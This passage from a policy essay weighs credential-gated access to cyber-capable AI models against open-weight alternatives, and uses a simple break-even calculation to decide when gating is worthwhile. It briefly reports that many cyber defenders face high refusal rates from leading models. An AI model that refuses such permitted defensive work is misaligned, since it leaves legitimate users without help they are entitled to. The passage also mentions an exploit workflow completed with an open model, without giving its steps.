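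Access rules may also protect developers from competition. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an opinion piece, argues that release requirements that burden cheaper developers protect the profits of more expensive ones, whatever mix of conviction and self-interest motivated them. This objection is strongest against laws that impose the same requirements on every developer, because a company that restricts only its own model turns away customers, who may go to a rival.

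Wybitul proposes published criteria and independent verifiers, which would make favouritism easier to detect. Those who qualify would still have an advantage, and smaller firms would still find it harder to meet the criteria. But withholding the model from everyone until it is safe for general release would leave defenders without help in the meantime. Many of them already face high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

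### Models without a gatekeeper

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so an attacker needs no credential to use one. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports an entire exploit workflow completed with a freely licensed model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose listed prices are less than a sixth of those for Fable 5. An attacker with a substitute that good has little reason to steal a credential.

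In the game, such a substitute lowers H. If open models cut it from 100 to 20, answering only holders would lose 294 + 20 = 314 and answering everyone would lose 400, so the credential would still be worthwhile. The two policies break even when

294 + H = 20H,

which gives H of about 15.5. Once open models can replace about 85 per cent of what attackers would gain, the developer should drop the credential and answer everyone. This assumes that honest users still value the answer at 1. If the open model serves them equally well, v falls along with H and the credential remains the better policy, though less then depends on the choice.

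Credentials are therefore most useful while the restricted model is well ahead of the open ones. OpenAI gives a similar reason for Daybreak, saying it wants trusted defenders to have its best models before attackers deploy comparable tools at scale. How much this helps depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before open models catch up.
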